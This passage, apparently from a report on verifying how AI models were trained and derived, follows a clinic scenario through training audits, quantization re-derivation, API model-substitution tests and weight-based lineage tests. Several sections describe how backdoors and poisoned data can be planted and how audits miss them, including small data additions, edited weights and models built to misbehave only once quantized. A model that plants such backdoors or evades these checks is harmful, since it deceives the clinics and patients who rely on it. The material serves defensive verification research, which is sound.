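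Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give sceptics of forging theoretical support. They calculated how much of the space of possible data points would imitate a given update to within a tolerance ε. Under mild assumptions, that volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d is 10 and r is 2, making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the bound 100 million times smaller.

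A point drawn at random from ordinary data will therefore almost never work as a forgery. Dixit and colleagues accept that somebody could engineer one, but expect it to look odd enough for a statistical test to detect. Their mathematics treats data as continuous, so it applies less directly to text.

The evidence favours the sceptics when the verifier has the same type of hardware as the developer and uses a tight tolerance, but it comes from small models. The largest that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights. A seed computed from the data gives better protection because it fixes the order in advance. Thudi and colleagues put no restriction on the order and noted that later work could add one. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic system for proving that a company has removed data, instead builds in defences against two published forging methods.

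### Data missing from the transcript

The seed doesn't stop a developer from training on undeclared data as well, and the memorization test can't find that data because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual.

The weights did move suspiciously far in that segment, which would have prompted a verifier to retrain it. Adding only 5% of a different kind of data, code from GitHub, had the same effect. If a developer spread the additions over much of the run, retraining a few random segments would probably expose them. A modest addition to a few segments would get through. Choi and colleagues list three things that their checks can miss:

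- Small additions of data. The checks can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.
- Small changes to the weights. A developer could edit the weights directly, and a slight edit would not stand out from the changes that training makes.
- Misreported settings. A false learning rate, which controls the size of each update, could disguise how much a stretch of training changed the model.

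They add that a combination of attacks might defeat checks that catch each one separately.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, such as a particular phrase in a request. Somebody at the laboratory could train the base model to call any drug combination safe when a note contains a certain code word. The model would behave normally on everything else, so its validation loss and test scores would hardly change.

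Planting a backdoor also takes little data. Souly and colleagues, cited by Liu and Sharma, found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as language models grow. Each segment of the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens. If an attacker needed 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each, those documents would make up 0.06% of one segment, about one-eightieth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried.

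Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much manipulation various checks allow. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights and tried to push it towards a wrong word in 100 cases where it had been close to undecided. Without any check, they succeeded in 86% of cases. A simplified version of the memorization test did not change that figure. Comparing weights after every step blocked all the attempts, but comparing them every 2,000 steps blocked none.

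In a longer run, Su and colleagues hit all 10 of their chosen targets, and the model's accuracy changed by about 0.02 percentage points, so ordinary testing would not have revealed this.

Their own method compares gradients, the changes computed from the data before the optimizer turns them into an update. It sets its tolerance using honest reruns on a range of GPUs. None of the manipulations tested succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, and the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals when the training setup stayed the same. Having five verifiers audit 5% of the run added about 14% to the computing required.

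This improves on comparing weights, especially for developers who can save only a few checkpoints. But the tolerance may not hold for a very different model or machine, and Su and colleagues did not consider attacks on the optimizer's saved state.

Liu and Sharma used their signed record to detect nearly all additions large enough to matter, but they had spread the additions evenly over the run. If a developer tampered with only ten updates, replaying 1% of the run would detect the tampering about one time in ten.

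### Checking the last layers at every step

Proof-of-Training-Steps, the protocol that Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose, looks for backdoors while training is still under way. It suits an auditor who works alongside the trainer, such as a team leader worried about a dishonest employee. Each check has three steps:

1. The trainer runs one training step and gives the auditor the new weights, the batch and the settings.
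2. The auditor loads the previous weights, freezes the early layers and repeats the step for the last layer or layers only.
3. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if they differ by more than honest reruns do.

The last layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Seddik and colleagues found that poisoned data strongly affects this layer, so the auditor can skip most of the model. A check took as little as a third of the time needed for a training step.

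The protocol was tested by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. One backdoor made the models refuse harmless requests, and another made them answer dangerous ones. When a quarter of the batch was poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on 69% to 88% of requests that contained the trigger.

The auditor could see the difference in three of the four models when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, a Llama model, the difference was visible only when 50% was poisoned, unless the auditor also rechecked some layers before the last. The protocol also caught a trainer who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

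Those conditions favour the auditor. Each batch held 16,384 tokens in examples of at most 128 tokens, so poisoning 10% of a batch meant adding at least a dozen bad examples to it. A pretraining batch of 20 million tokens is about 1,200 times as large. The 300 poisoned documents in the earlier example would make up 1.5% of such a batch if they were all in it, and far less if the attacker scattered them through the run. The experiments don't show whether the last layers would reveal such a small share.

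Seddik and colleagues also leave larger models, pretraining and reinforcement learning to future work. The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method is a poor fit for LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, because LoRA doesn't adjust the layers that the auditor checks. Checking less often saves money, but in the Llama model, detection got worse when the auditor checked several steps together.

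For any transcript, retraining shows only whether the declared data produced the recorded weights. If the trainer declares a poisoned batch and nobody notices the trigger in it, the retrained weights will still match the recorded ones, so somebody also has to examine the data.

### Data that the model writes during training

In reinforcement learning, a seed can't fix the data order in advance because the model generates training data during the run. The developer also knows the current weights while that data is being generated, so a dishonest developer could keep the answers that push the model in a chosen direction.

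*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier might instead check that the developer did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack. The verifier would then have to examine both the answers and the program that produced and scored them. A curriculum, in which the developer arranges the data from easy to hard, also conflicts with a random order.

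Text that another model wrote before training began is less of a problem, because the developer can hash it like any other document. The transcript can then show that the training run used the text, but not which model wrote it.

Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't reliably estimate the share of training that a seed can't cover. Nearly all current chat and coding models go through some reinforcement learning, usually after pretraining. That order matters because a verifier could use a seed to check the laboratory's pretraining up to the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, but the company started from the final model. Step-by-step checks like those of Seddik and colleagues don't require a fixed data order, so they may suit reinforcement learning better if they prove to work on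 it.

### Inspecting data without releasing it

All of these checks require access to data, code or weights that the developer would rather keep secret. Su and colleagues' scheme sends the evidence for the audited intervals to everyone on the auditing committee and includes no way to keep it private.

Like Shavit, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer supply the data and weights only on a secure cluster. Baker and colleagues envision a small cluster that both sides can physically guard, with hardware and software that neither has compromised. The verifier may also have secrets there, such as the weights of an AI model that inspects the data. Much of this technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

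Baker and colleagues describe several ways that software inside the cluster could examine the data without showing it to anybody. It could compare word frequencies with those of normal text, trace a random sample back to a public dataset or a supplier, or measure how well an existing model predicts the text. A capable AI model could also search for malicious content. None of these checks is reliable alone. An attacker may have planted text in the public dataset, and a trigger made of ordinary words would be hard to recognise.

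Checking whether a developer trained on one particular text requires less disclosure. With the record that Liu and Sharma designed, somebody who already has the text can do this without seeing the rest of the training data. A hospital, for example, could check a passage from its original notes that includes a patient's name. The result would be reliable only if the developer had not tampered with the checking software.

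### Attacks that remain open

Baker and colleagues had in mind governments that might cheat on an agreement about training runs using thousands of chips for months. That is a harder case than a company and its hospitals, so their list of unsolved problems is longer.

- The declared code may be malicious. A program that claims to train a model could load results prepared in advance. Verifiers can insist that the code has the standard structure of a training program and run its parts separately, which leaves less room for tricks.
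- The developer may exaggerate the computing power that a declared run used, in order to explain why chips were busy with a secret one. Code padded with useless operations looks like the hardest version to counter.
- Rules of thumb about how training normally progresses are imprecise, which makes it harder to tell an unusual honest run from a false one.
- New attacks may appear, since no theory rules out a method that nobody has thought of.

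A transcript also describes only one run. A perfect record of the company's declared training would not rule out that the company had trained another model on the uncleaned notes and published that model's behaviour in some other form. Baker and colleagues therefore combine repeated training with security features in chips, devices that monitor data centres, interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection.

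They expect cheats to be able to get around the technical measures until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, though their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. An employee who saw the uncleaned clinical notes go into the training run could settle the matter sooner than any test on the checkpoints.

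## Following a model through fine-tuning, quantization and hosting

A training transcript covers one developer's run, but three parties worked on the clinic's model. The laboratory trained it, the company fine-tuned it on clinical notes, and the volunteer cut it down to 4 bits per weight. Suppose that the clinic later gets tired of running the model on its office computer and pays an online service to run it instead. Even if everybody kept good records, few of them would still apply at the end:

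| Step | Signature | Model card | Training transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fine-tunes the model | The laboratory's no longer matches the files; the company can add its own | The `base_model` line names the laboratory's model, if the company fills it in | The laboratory's ends where the company's training begins |
| The volunteer quantizes it | The company's no longer matches; the volunteer can add one | The `base_model` line names the company's model, but the test scores are for the 16-bit version | Quantization involves no training, so there is nothing to add |
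| The service hosts it | The clinic has no files to check | The clinic reads whatever the service displays | The clinic has no weights to compare with the last checkpoint |

Each new signature names only the newest publisher, so the link to the previous model rests on that publisher's word in the `base_model` line.

Some developers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and publish it as a separate file. This leaves the base model's files unchanged, so a user can check them against the laboratory's signature and the adapter against the company's. These checks no longer work once somebody combines the two into a single set of weights, as the volunteer might before quantizing them.

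### Families of models on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* uses the base-model tags of 1.86 million models to draw family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members, including IBM's base model and its 18 direct descendants, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantized. The other 128 models descend from two of the fine-tuned ones. If the owners of those two each deleted the base-model line from their model card, most of the family could no longer be traced to IBM through the tags.

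Derived models tend to have less documentation than their parents. A parent's card is about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derived models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The clinic, two steps from the laboratory, can therefore expect much less documentation than the laboratory wrote.

Licences also change, and differed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, even though a developer can't normally remove conditions that somebody else imposed. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models prohibits some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the terms. Developers most often replace it with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has such provisions. A clinic that reads only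 the licence on the volunteer's page could break the laboratory's terms without knowing it, so it should read the licence of every ancestor it can find.

The trees include only recorded relationships and treat different sizes of the same developer's model as unrelated, so the true families are larger.

### Repeating the quantization

An outsider can test a quantized model's `base_model` line by re-derivation. The clinic, or somebody it trusts, quantizes the company's 16-bit files in the same way and compares the result with the volunteer's file. If the hashes match, the volunteer's file is exactly what honest quantization of the company's model produces.

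Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often publishers record enough to make this possible. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that had no weight files, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one typical file from each and looked for four things:

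- the source weights, at full precision;
- the quantization program and its version;
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one. This is a file of statistics, collected by running the model on sample text, that tells the program which weights matter most;
- the environment in which somebody built the quantization program, such as the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

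None of the 198 repositories had all four. All of them lacked the environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates.

The source weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the 198. This is an upper limit, because Liu and Tsai accepted full-precision weights from whichever repository the card named as the base model. For a fine-tuned model, that may be the parent rather than the model the publisher quantized. If the volunteer's card named the laboratory's model instead of the company's, the clinic could download those weights and quantize them correctly, but the result would never match. When they required the repository itself to contain a full-precision copy, the number fell to 111.

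Someone may still be able to reproduce these files despite the score of zero. The study required a complete record so that a mismatch would have only one explanation, but a checker can also guess the missing details and try several combinations. If one of them produces the right hash, the checker has reproduced the file. A failed guess proves nothing, because the checker may have missed the right combination.

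### Two missing details

Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories from one publisher, known as bartowski, who discloses more than most. The repositories held versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 7 billion weights. For each repository, they tried to re-derive two files, one in a mostly 4-bit format and one in an 8-bit format. Using only what the cards provided, they could reproduce one of the eight files, the 8-bit version of the largest model.

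The first missing detail was the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor, or block of weights. A quantization program can store each tensor at a different precision. The cards named a standard preset, but for three of the four models the publisher had changed the precision of some tensors. The finished file lists the precision of every tensor, so a checker can copy the recipe from there. With the recipe, all 23 quantized versions that the publisher offered of the smallest model could be reproduced, while none could be from the card alone.

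The second detail was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. Programs often multiply two numbers and add a third. Some processors can do this in one operation and round once at the end, while separate operations round twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. If it also rounds the product, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01.

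Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are tiny. But the quantization program tries several scales for each block of weights and picks the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference decides which one it picks, and the stored weights change.

With both details supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86, the type of processor in most office computers, and five on arm64, the type in recent Apple computers. Two of the three failures on arm64 were harmless, because the processors had stored blocks of zeros as different bytes that mean the same thing. The remaining file, the 4-bit version of the largest model, failed on both. The publisher had made it with an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is built on. Liu and Tsai never found an environment that reproduced the file, and their best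 attempt matched 170 of its 339 tensors.

On x86, the newer releases already turned contraction off by default, so a checker needed only the recipe. Somebody willing to guess can therefore reproduce at least three of the 198 files in the main study. The number is probably much higher, but nobody has tried the rest.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same model and sample text, their values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. A publisher who uses an importance matrix therefore has to publish the file itself, not just describe how they made it.

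### What the volunteer should sign

The volunteer could sign the quantized file. The clinic would then know who published it, but not whether it is a faithful conversion of the company's model. A dishonest volunteer could change a few weights so that the model labels a dangerous drug combination as safe, and then sign the altered file. That signature and the company's signature on the 16-bit files would both be valid, but nothing would connect the two.

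A checker who requantizes the model and accepts small differences can miss an attack hidden in them. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, honest builds made with different settings differed in 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very little. Liu and Tsai estimated that a checker who didn't know the original environment would have to tolerate about 2 million small edits. They also attacked the model by slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change. The same method failed on a sum, so it isn't reliable, but it could still be dangerous in a clinic if it worked on some drug names.

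An exact comparison catches every such edit, provided that honest builds always match. With contraction turned off, builds on the two types of processor produced identical files in all four formats of the main comparison, and any loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero. In September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn contraction off by default. Changing that default would be the easiest improvement available.

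For a complete record, the volunteer would sign a manifest that contains:

1. the hash of the source weights;
2. the recipe, including the precision of every tensor;
3. the hash of the importance matrix, with the file itself available for download;
4. the release of the quantization program, the compiler, the type of processor and the contraction setting;
5. the hashes of the tokenizer, the chat template (which arranges a conversation into the form that the model expects) and other accompanying data;
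6. the hash of the finished file.

Anyone could then repeat the quantization and publish the result in a transparency log. The clinic would only have to look up that result, and one honest person repeating the work would be enough to expose a false file.

The source weights must be linked to the developer separately. Publishers usually convert the developer's original files to a 16-bit GGUF file before quantizing it, so the first hash is often of the publisher's own conversion. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one model and got an exact match, so a checker can in principle follow the chain back to the files the developer signed.

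Checking only a random sample of the file would save little. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker had changed 100 of them, a checker would have to re-derive roughly 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding a changed one. The checker would need to download the source weights anyway, so it makes more sense to re-derive every block.

None of this helps if the source weights are malicious. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study that Liu and Tsai cite, describes a way to prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it. If the company did this, the volunteer could quantize the model honestly, every hash would match, and the clinic would still run a harmful model. Tests on the 16-bit version might miss this, so the clinic should insist on tests of the 4-bit file, even after a successful re-derivation.

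### Why fine-tuning is harder to repeat

A quantization program handles each block of weights once, so a rounding difference in one block doesn't affect the next. In fine-tuning, as in any training, such differences build up from step to step. GPUs make rounding differences likely because they split long sums into many parts, and the order of addition affects the rounding.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains an adapter. Neither method produced the same weights twice, even with the same random seed. The training software's deterministic mode made runs repeatable, with no extra overhead in these small experiments. But runs in that mode differed from ordinary runs from the first steps. A company therefore has to turn the mode on before training, because a checker can't use it later to reproduce an ordinary run.

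Deterministic mode also only guarantees a repeatable result on the same kind of machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that any training step gives identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. They had to fix the order of every sum, forbid the combined multiply-and-add operation, and generate random numbers in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware. Anyone can now repeat a single step at home and compare the result with the published hash.

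On 48 GPUs, training took about five times as long as with optimised standard software. Few laboratories would accept that for a large base model. More might accept it for a fine-tuning run that normally takes a day, especially if a hospital required this method before sharing its notes.

The checker would still need those notes, and the hospitals would have to agree to let the checker see them. The volunteer's inputs, by contrast, can all be public.

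### Merged models

Developers can also combine the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.40 in the other, it becomes 0.30 in the merged model. Since 0.10 and 0.50 also average to 0.30, nobody can work out the parents from the merged file alone.

A merged model's lineage has several branches. If two models are merged, and each was itself made by merging two others, the result has four grandparents, each of which may have its own licence and training data. Someone who wants to know whether a flaw in an older model affects the merged model has to trace every branch.

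*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of derived model. If they became common, nearly every model on Hugging Face might end up in one huge family, and a user would then learn very little from knowing that two models belong to the same family. The study's measurements of family depth count only the first parent listed for each merge, so they leave out part of the ancestry.

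Simple merges should be easier to repeat than fine-tuning, because they need no training data. A developer who published the hashes of the parent models, the formula, the proportions and the software version would give others most of what they need to recreate the merged file.

### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the company had asked a large commercial model to summarise 50,000 invented patient records, and had then trained a small model on the summaries. The student would learn some of the teacher's medical knowledge, its way of phrasing things and probably some of its mistakes. It would contain none of the teacher's weights, and might have a different number of them.

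The usual evidence of ancestry is therefore missing. No hashes match, nobody can calculate the student's weights from the teacher's, and tests that compare two models' weights have no inherited weights to find. The teacher still clearly belongs to the student's lineage, even though the student isn't a derived model in the narrow sense. Adhikesaven and colleagues would count the teacher as a direct dependency because it affected the training.

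The student's ancestry is more confusing if it starts from an existing open model, because its weights come from that model and much of its behaviour comes from the teacher. The family trees on Hugging Face cover fine-tuned, quantized and merged models and adapters, so they would show the open model but omit the teacher.

The description of the training data should include the teacher's name and version, the date it wrote the summaries, and the instructions the company gave it. If the company also keeps a training transcript, it can show that it trained on exactly these summaries. To confirm which model wrote them, a checker would need evidence from the teacher's provider, such as usage logs, which the provider may not have kept.

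### When the model runs on somebody else's server

A clinic that uses a model through an online service has no weights to hash. Even if the service published signed weights, the clinic wouldn't know whether the service was using them to answer its questions.

Services have a reason to secretly substitute smaller models, because they cost less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The researchers tested 24 models from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on their answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right when accessed through Google, while the model resellers sold under that name got about 37%. The researchers note that failing such an identity check is evidence of substitution, but not proof.

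The problem extends beyond unofficial resellers. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial services that give customers access to many companies' models and found models silently replaced by others.

If the model is open, the clinic could ask the service and its own copy the same question, but even an honest service's answer would often not match word for word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that answers can differ between types of GPU, and with the number of requests processed together, even when the weights, question and software are the same and randomness is turned off.

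Engineers can remove some of these differences. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 8 billion weights. This slowed the system by about 61.5%, though other developers later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. Few services will give up a third of their capacity to make their customers' checks easier, so customers need a statistical test.

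### A test for substituted models

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for services that answer only some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, and does the following:

1. Send the service 200 ordinary requests and save the replies.
2. Use the copy to calculate how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it.
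3. Adjust for the service's settings. Services choose different temperatures, for example, and a higher temperature makes all the replies more surprising. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores balance out around zero.
4. Count the replies that are still very surprising, and compare the number with a limit.

The score for a reply is:

z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √(Σσ²)

Here s is the surprise of each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. H is the expected surprise at that point if the model itself had chosen the token, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over all tokens in the reply. For a reply with a total surprise of 140, an expected total of 100 and a total variance of 100, z is (140 − 100) ÷ √100 = 4. The test counts every reply with z above 3.

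To set the limit, the auditor runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest service might use. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the limit was five replies in 200.

The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest services offering two open models. The highest false-positive rate for any service was 6.9% of audits, and the rates for most of the others were well under 1%. The researchers then simulated substitution by replacing 10% of the replies with real replies from other models. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

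The most similar models were the hardest to detect. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the advertised model, the test detected it 33% of the time with short replies and 69% with long ones. Doubling the number of requests raised these figures to 62% and 93%. But the test almost never detected long replies from the developer's own copy of the older version, even when they made up a quarter of all replies.

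Quantized copies also often pass. The test almost never flagged services running a 4-bit version of the Qwen model. With long replies, it flagged services running a 4-bit version of the other model, Google's Gemma 4, in 2% to 53% of audits. A clinic paying for the 16-bit version can't rely on this test to confirm that it is getting that version.

A flag isn't proof of fraud either. One service openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. In another experiment, when the researchers left out the settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits, apparently because that service uses such a setting.

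This need to allow for honest variation makes the problem difficult. An earlier test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had outperformed two older ones at spotting a 4-bit substitute. But when Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate the same range of settings as their own test, it detected none of the 10% substitutions.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) use a more sensitive test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* They ask a service for random numbers and strings, because each model's choices are biased in their own way. They compared 15 pairs of services offering the same model and found differences in 14, which they attributed to quantization and software. Whether those services were serving "the same model" depends on what they promised, so a contract with a hosting service should state the precision as well as the model's name. A dishonest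 service could also recognise requests for random numbers more easily than ordinary questions, and send them to the real model.

### Hosted models with secret weights

Cursor's customers couldn't have used Mei and colleagues' test on Composer 2, because they have no copy of its weights. They could still find out whether the model had changed since they last evaluated it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two words. Even a slight change to the model can change which word is more likely.

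To find such inputs, they send each random text to the service three times, with the randomness of the replies set as low as possible, and keep any text that gets more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services they tried. They later send the same inputs again and compare the answers. They tested the method on 131 combinations of model and provider, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only the text of the replies.

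Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at worst, affected 16% of requests to one of its models. A clinic could run such a test every night and repeat its own drug test whenever it detected a change. To know which model it had been using in the first place, the clinic would still need evidence from the host, such as a statement from secure hardware about which weights the hardware has loaded.

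## Testing for shared ancestry from the weights alone

Even if a host proves which weights it has loaded, a customer doesn't know where those weights came from. Suppose the company publishes its clinical model and claims on the model card that it trained it from scratch, but the laboratory suspects that the company started from the laboratory's base model. Fine-tuning would have changed every hash, the company kept no training transcript, and its signature shows only that it released the files, so the laboratory's best remaining evidence is the weights.

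A test for shared ancestry checks whether two models' weights descend from a common set. This is the case if one developer fine-tuned another's model, or if both started from the same older model. Models trained separately from different random starting weights don't share ancestry, even if they have the same design and training data.

A positive test for shared ancestry doesn't show which model came first or what data either developer used. The test also doesn't cover distillation, since the student inherits none of the teacher's weights.

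### Comparing two models block by block

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether two models share ancestry using only their weight files, without running either model. The method relies on residual blocks, the repeated units that make up nearly all current language models. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest design, the correction uses two matrices, or tables of weights. The first spreads the input over more neurons, and the second brings the result back to the original size.

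The method has four steps:

1. Multiply the two matrices in each block. The product is a square matrix.
2. Remove the part that all trained models share. Training tends to leave similar values along the diagonal of this product, whoever does the training, so the method subtracts the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry.
3. Compare what remains. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of numbers in the same proportions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The method compares every block in one model with every block in the other, finds the best pairing and averages the results into a lineage score.
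4. Calibrate. Score the reference model against models that are known to be unrelated to it, and call the suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them.

If M is the product, d its number of rows, tr(M) the sum of its diagonal and I the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), the remainder in step 2 is:

R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

Suppose the product in one block of the laboratory's model has the rows (−3, 1) and (1, −3), and the product in an unrelated model has the rows (−3, 1) and (−1, −3). Their cosine similarity is 0.9, mostly because both have −3s on the diagonal. Subtracting the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the laboratory's model and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) for the other, and the similarity drops to 0. After the same subtraction, a fine-tuned copy with the rows (−3, 1.1) and (0.9, −3) would still score 0.995 against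 the laboratory's model.

The subtraction makes less difference in real models. Independently trained small language models had an average similarity of 0.027 without it and 0.0015 with it, and related models scored far higher in both cases.

The multiplication in step 1 matters more if somebody has tried to hide a copy. They can rearrange the copy's weights without changing its answers, which can ruin a direct comparison of the two files. But the product of the matrices stays the same under the rearrangements that Thakur and Khoury tried.

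### Tests on small models and on LLaMA-2

Thakur and Khoury first tested the method on models they had trained themselves, so they knew the true ancestry. One test used 52 pairs of small networks, 30 related and 22 unrelated. Another used 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. In both tests, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The language models' scores were:

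| Relation to the reference model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30% to 70% of the weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled from it | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

These were fairly easy cases. The fine-tuned models had gone through their new training data only once, and an ordinary cosine comparison of the weights also separated all the pairs. The new method did better when Thakur and Khoury disguised fine-tuned versions of four public models, each of which had 7 or 8 billion weights. The ordinary comparison lost more than 93% of its signal, while the new score hardly changed.

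The clinic's file has 4 bits per weight, fewer than any language model in the table. In another test, on small networks, some of the quantized models also had 4 bits per weight, and all the quantized models scored at least 0.97.

Thakur and Khoury then compared the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models. Three were documented descendants of LLaMA-2. Its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996, but CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further, scored only 0.336. The other seven had the same architecture but different origins, and all scored close to zero. Their scores were below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, although its table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. CodeLlama's score was still 840 times that higher figure, so the method classified all ten correctly.

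A score of 0.336 means little without those seven comparisons. Some unrelated pairs of the small networks scored as high as 0.20, while the highest score for an unrelated pair of language models was 0.004, so an auditor can't apply one type of model's threshold to another.

The method also needs both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. It can't compare LLaMA with GPT-2, for example.

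### What seven unrelated models can prove

With only seven comparison models, the statistical evidence is weaker than the huge gap in scores suggests. If the suspect were unrelated to LLaMA-2 and no different in kind from the other seven, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting the highest score.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated. With n unrelated models for comparison, the method can only guarantee that a positive result has a p-value of at most:

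1 ÷ (n + 1)

With seven unrelated models, the bound is 1/8, or 12.5%. The calculation uses only the ranking, so a suspect that scores 0.9 gets the same bound as one that barely beats the others. An auditor needs 19 unrelated models to reach the usual 5%, and 99 to reach 1%.

The models needed to calibrate the test are hard to find because they must share the suspect model's architecture and each must come from its own training run. Twenty fine-tuned versions of OpenLLaMA would count roughly as one model, since they all have the same ancestor. Training 19 large models from scratch just to calibrate a test is impractical.

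The gap is still good evidence. If unrelated models score around 0.0001, a score of 0.336 seems very unlikely to arise by chance. But to calculate how unlikely, the auditor has to assume a distribution for the scores of unrelated models, and seven examples are too few to check that assumption.

### Shuffling the neurons

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare two models without needing any others. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so if the two models started from different random numbers, neuron 500 in one has no special connection with neuron 500 in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, those two neurons will usually still resemble each other.

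Zhu and colleagues shuffle one model's neurons many times and measure its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The p-value is exact if the training treated all neurons alike, as standard methods do. A faster version matches each neuron with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the matched neurons are in the same positions.

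The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The faster version gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. A separate comparison confirmed that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, shares ancestry with Llama 2.

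The test also correctly found no relationship between two models trained on the same data with the same method, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. This result is reassuring for a developer who has used the same public dataset as a competitor.

Anybody who reorders the neurons of a copied model can defeat the exact test. Zhu and colleagues designed a robust version that first works out which neurons in the two models correspond. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2. It still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs.

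Thakur and Khoury's score has a similar trade-off. It ignores the order of neurons within a block, which makes shared ancestry harder to disguise but also means that shuffling those neurons can't provide the missing comparisons.

### Comparing answers instead of weights

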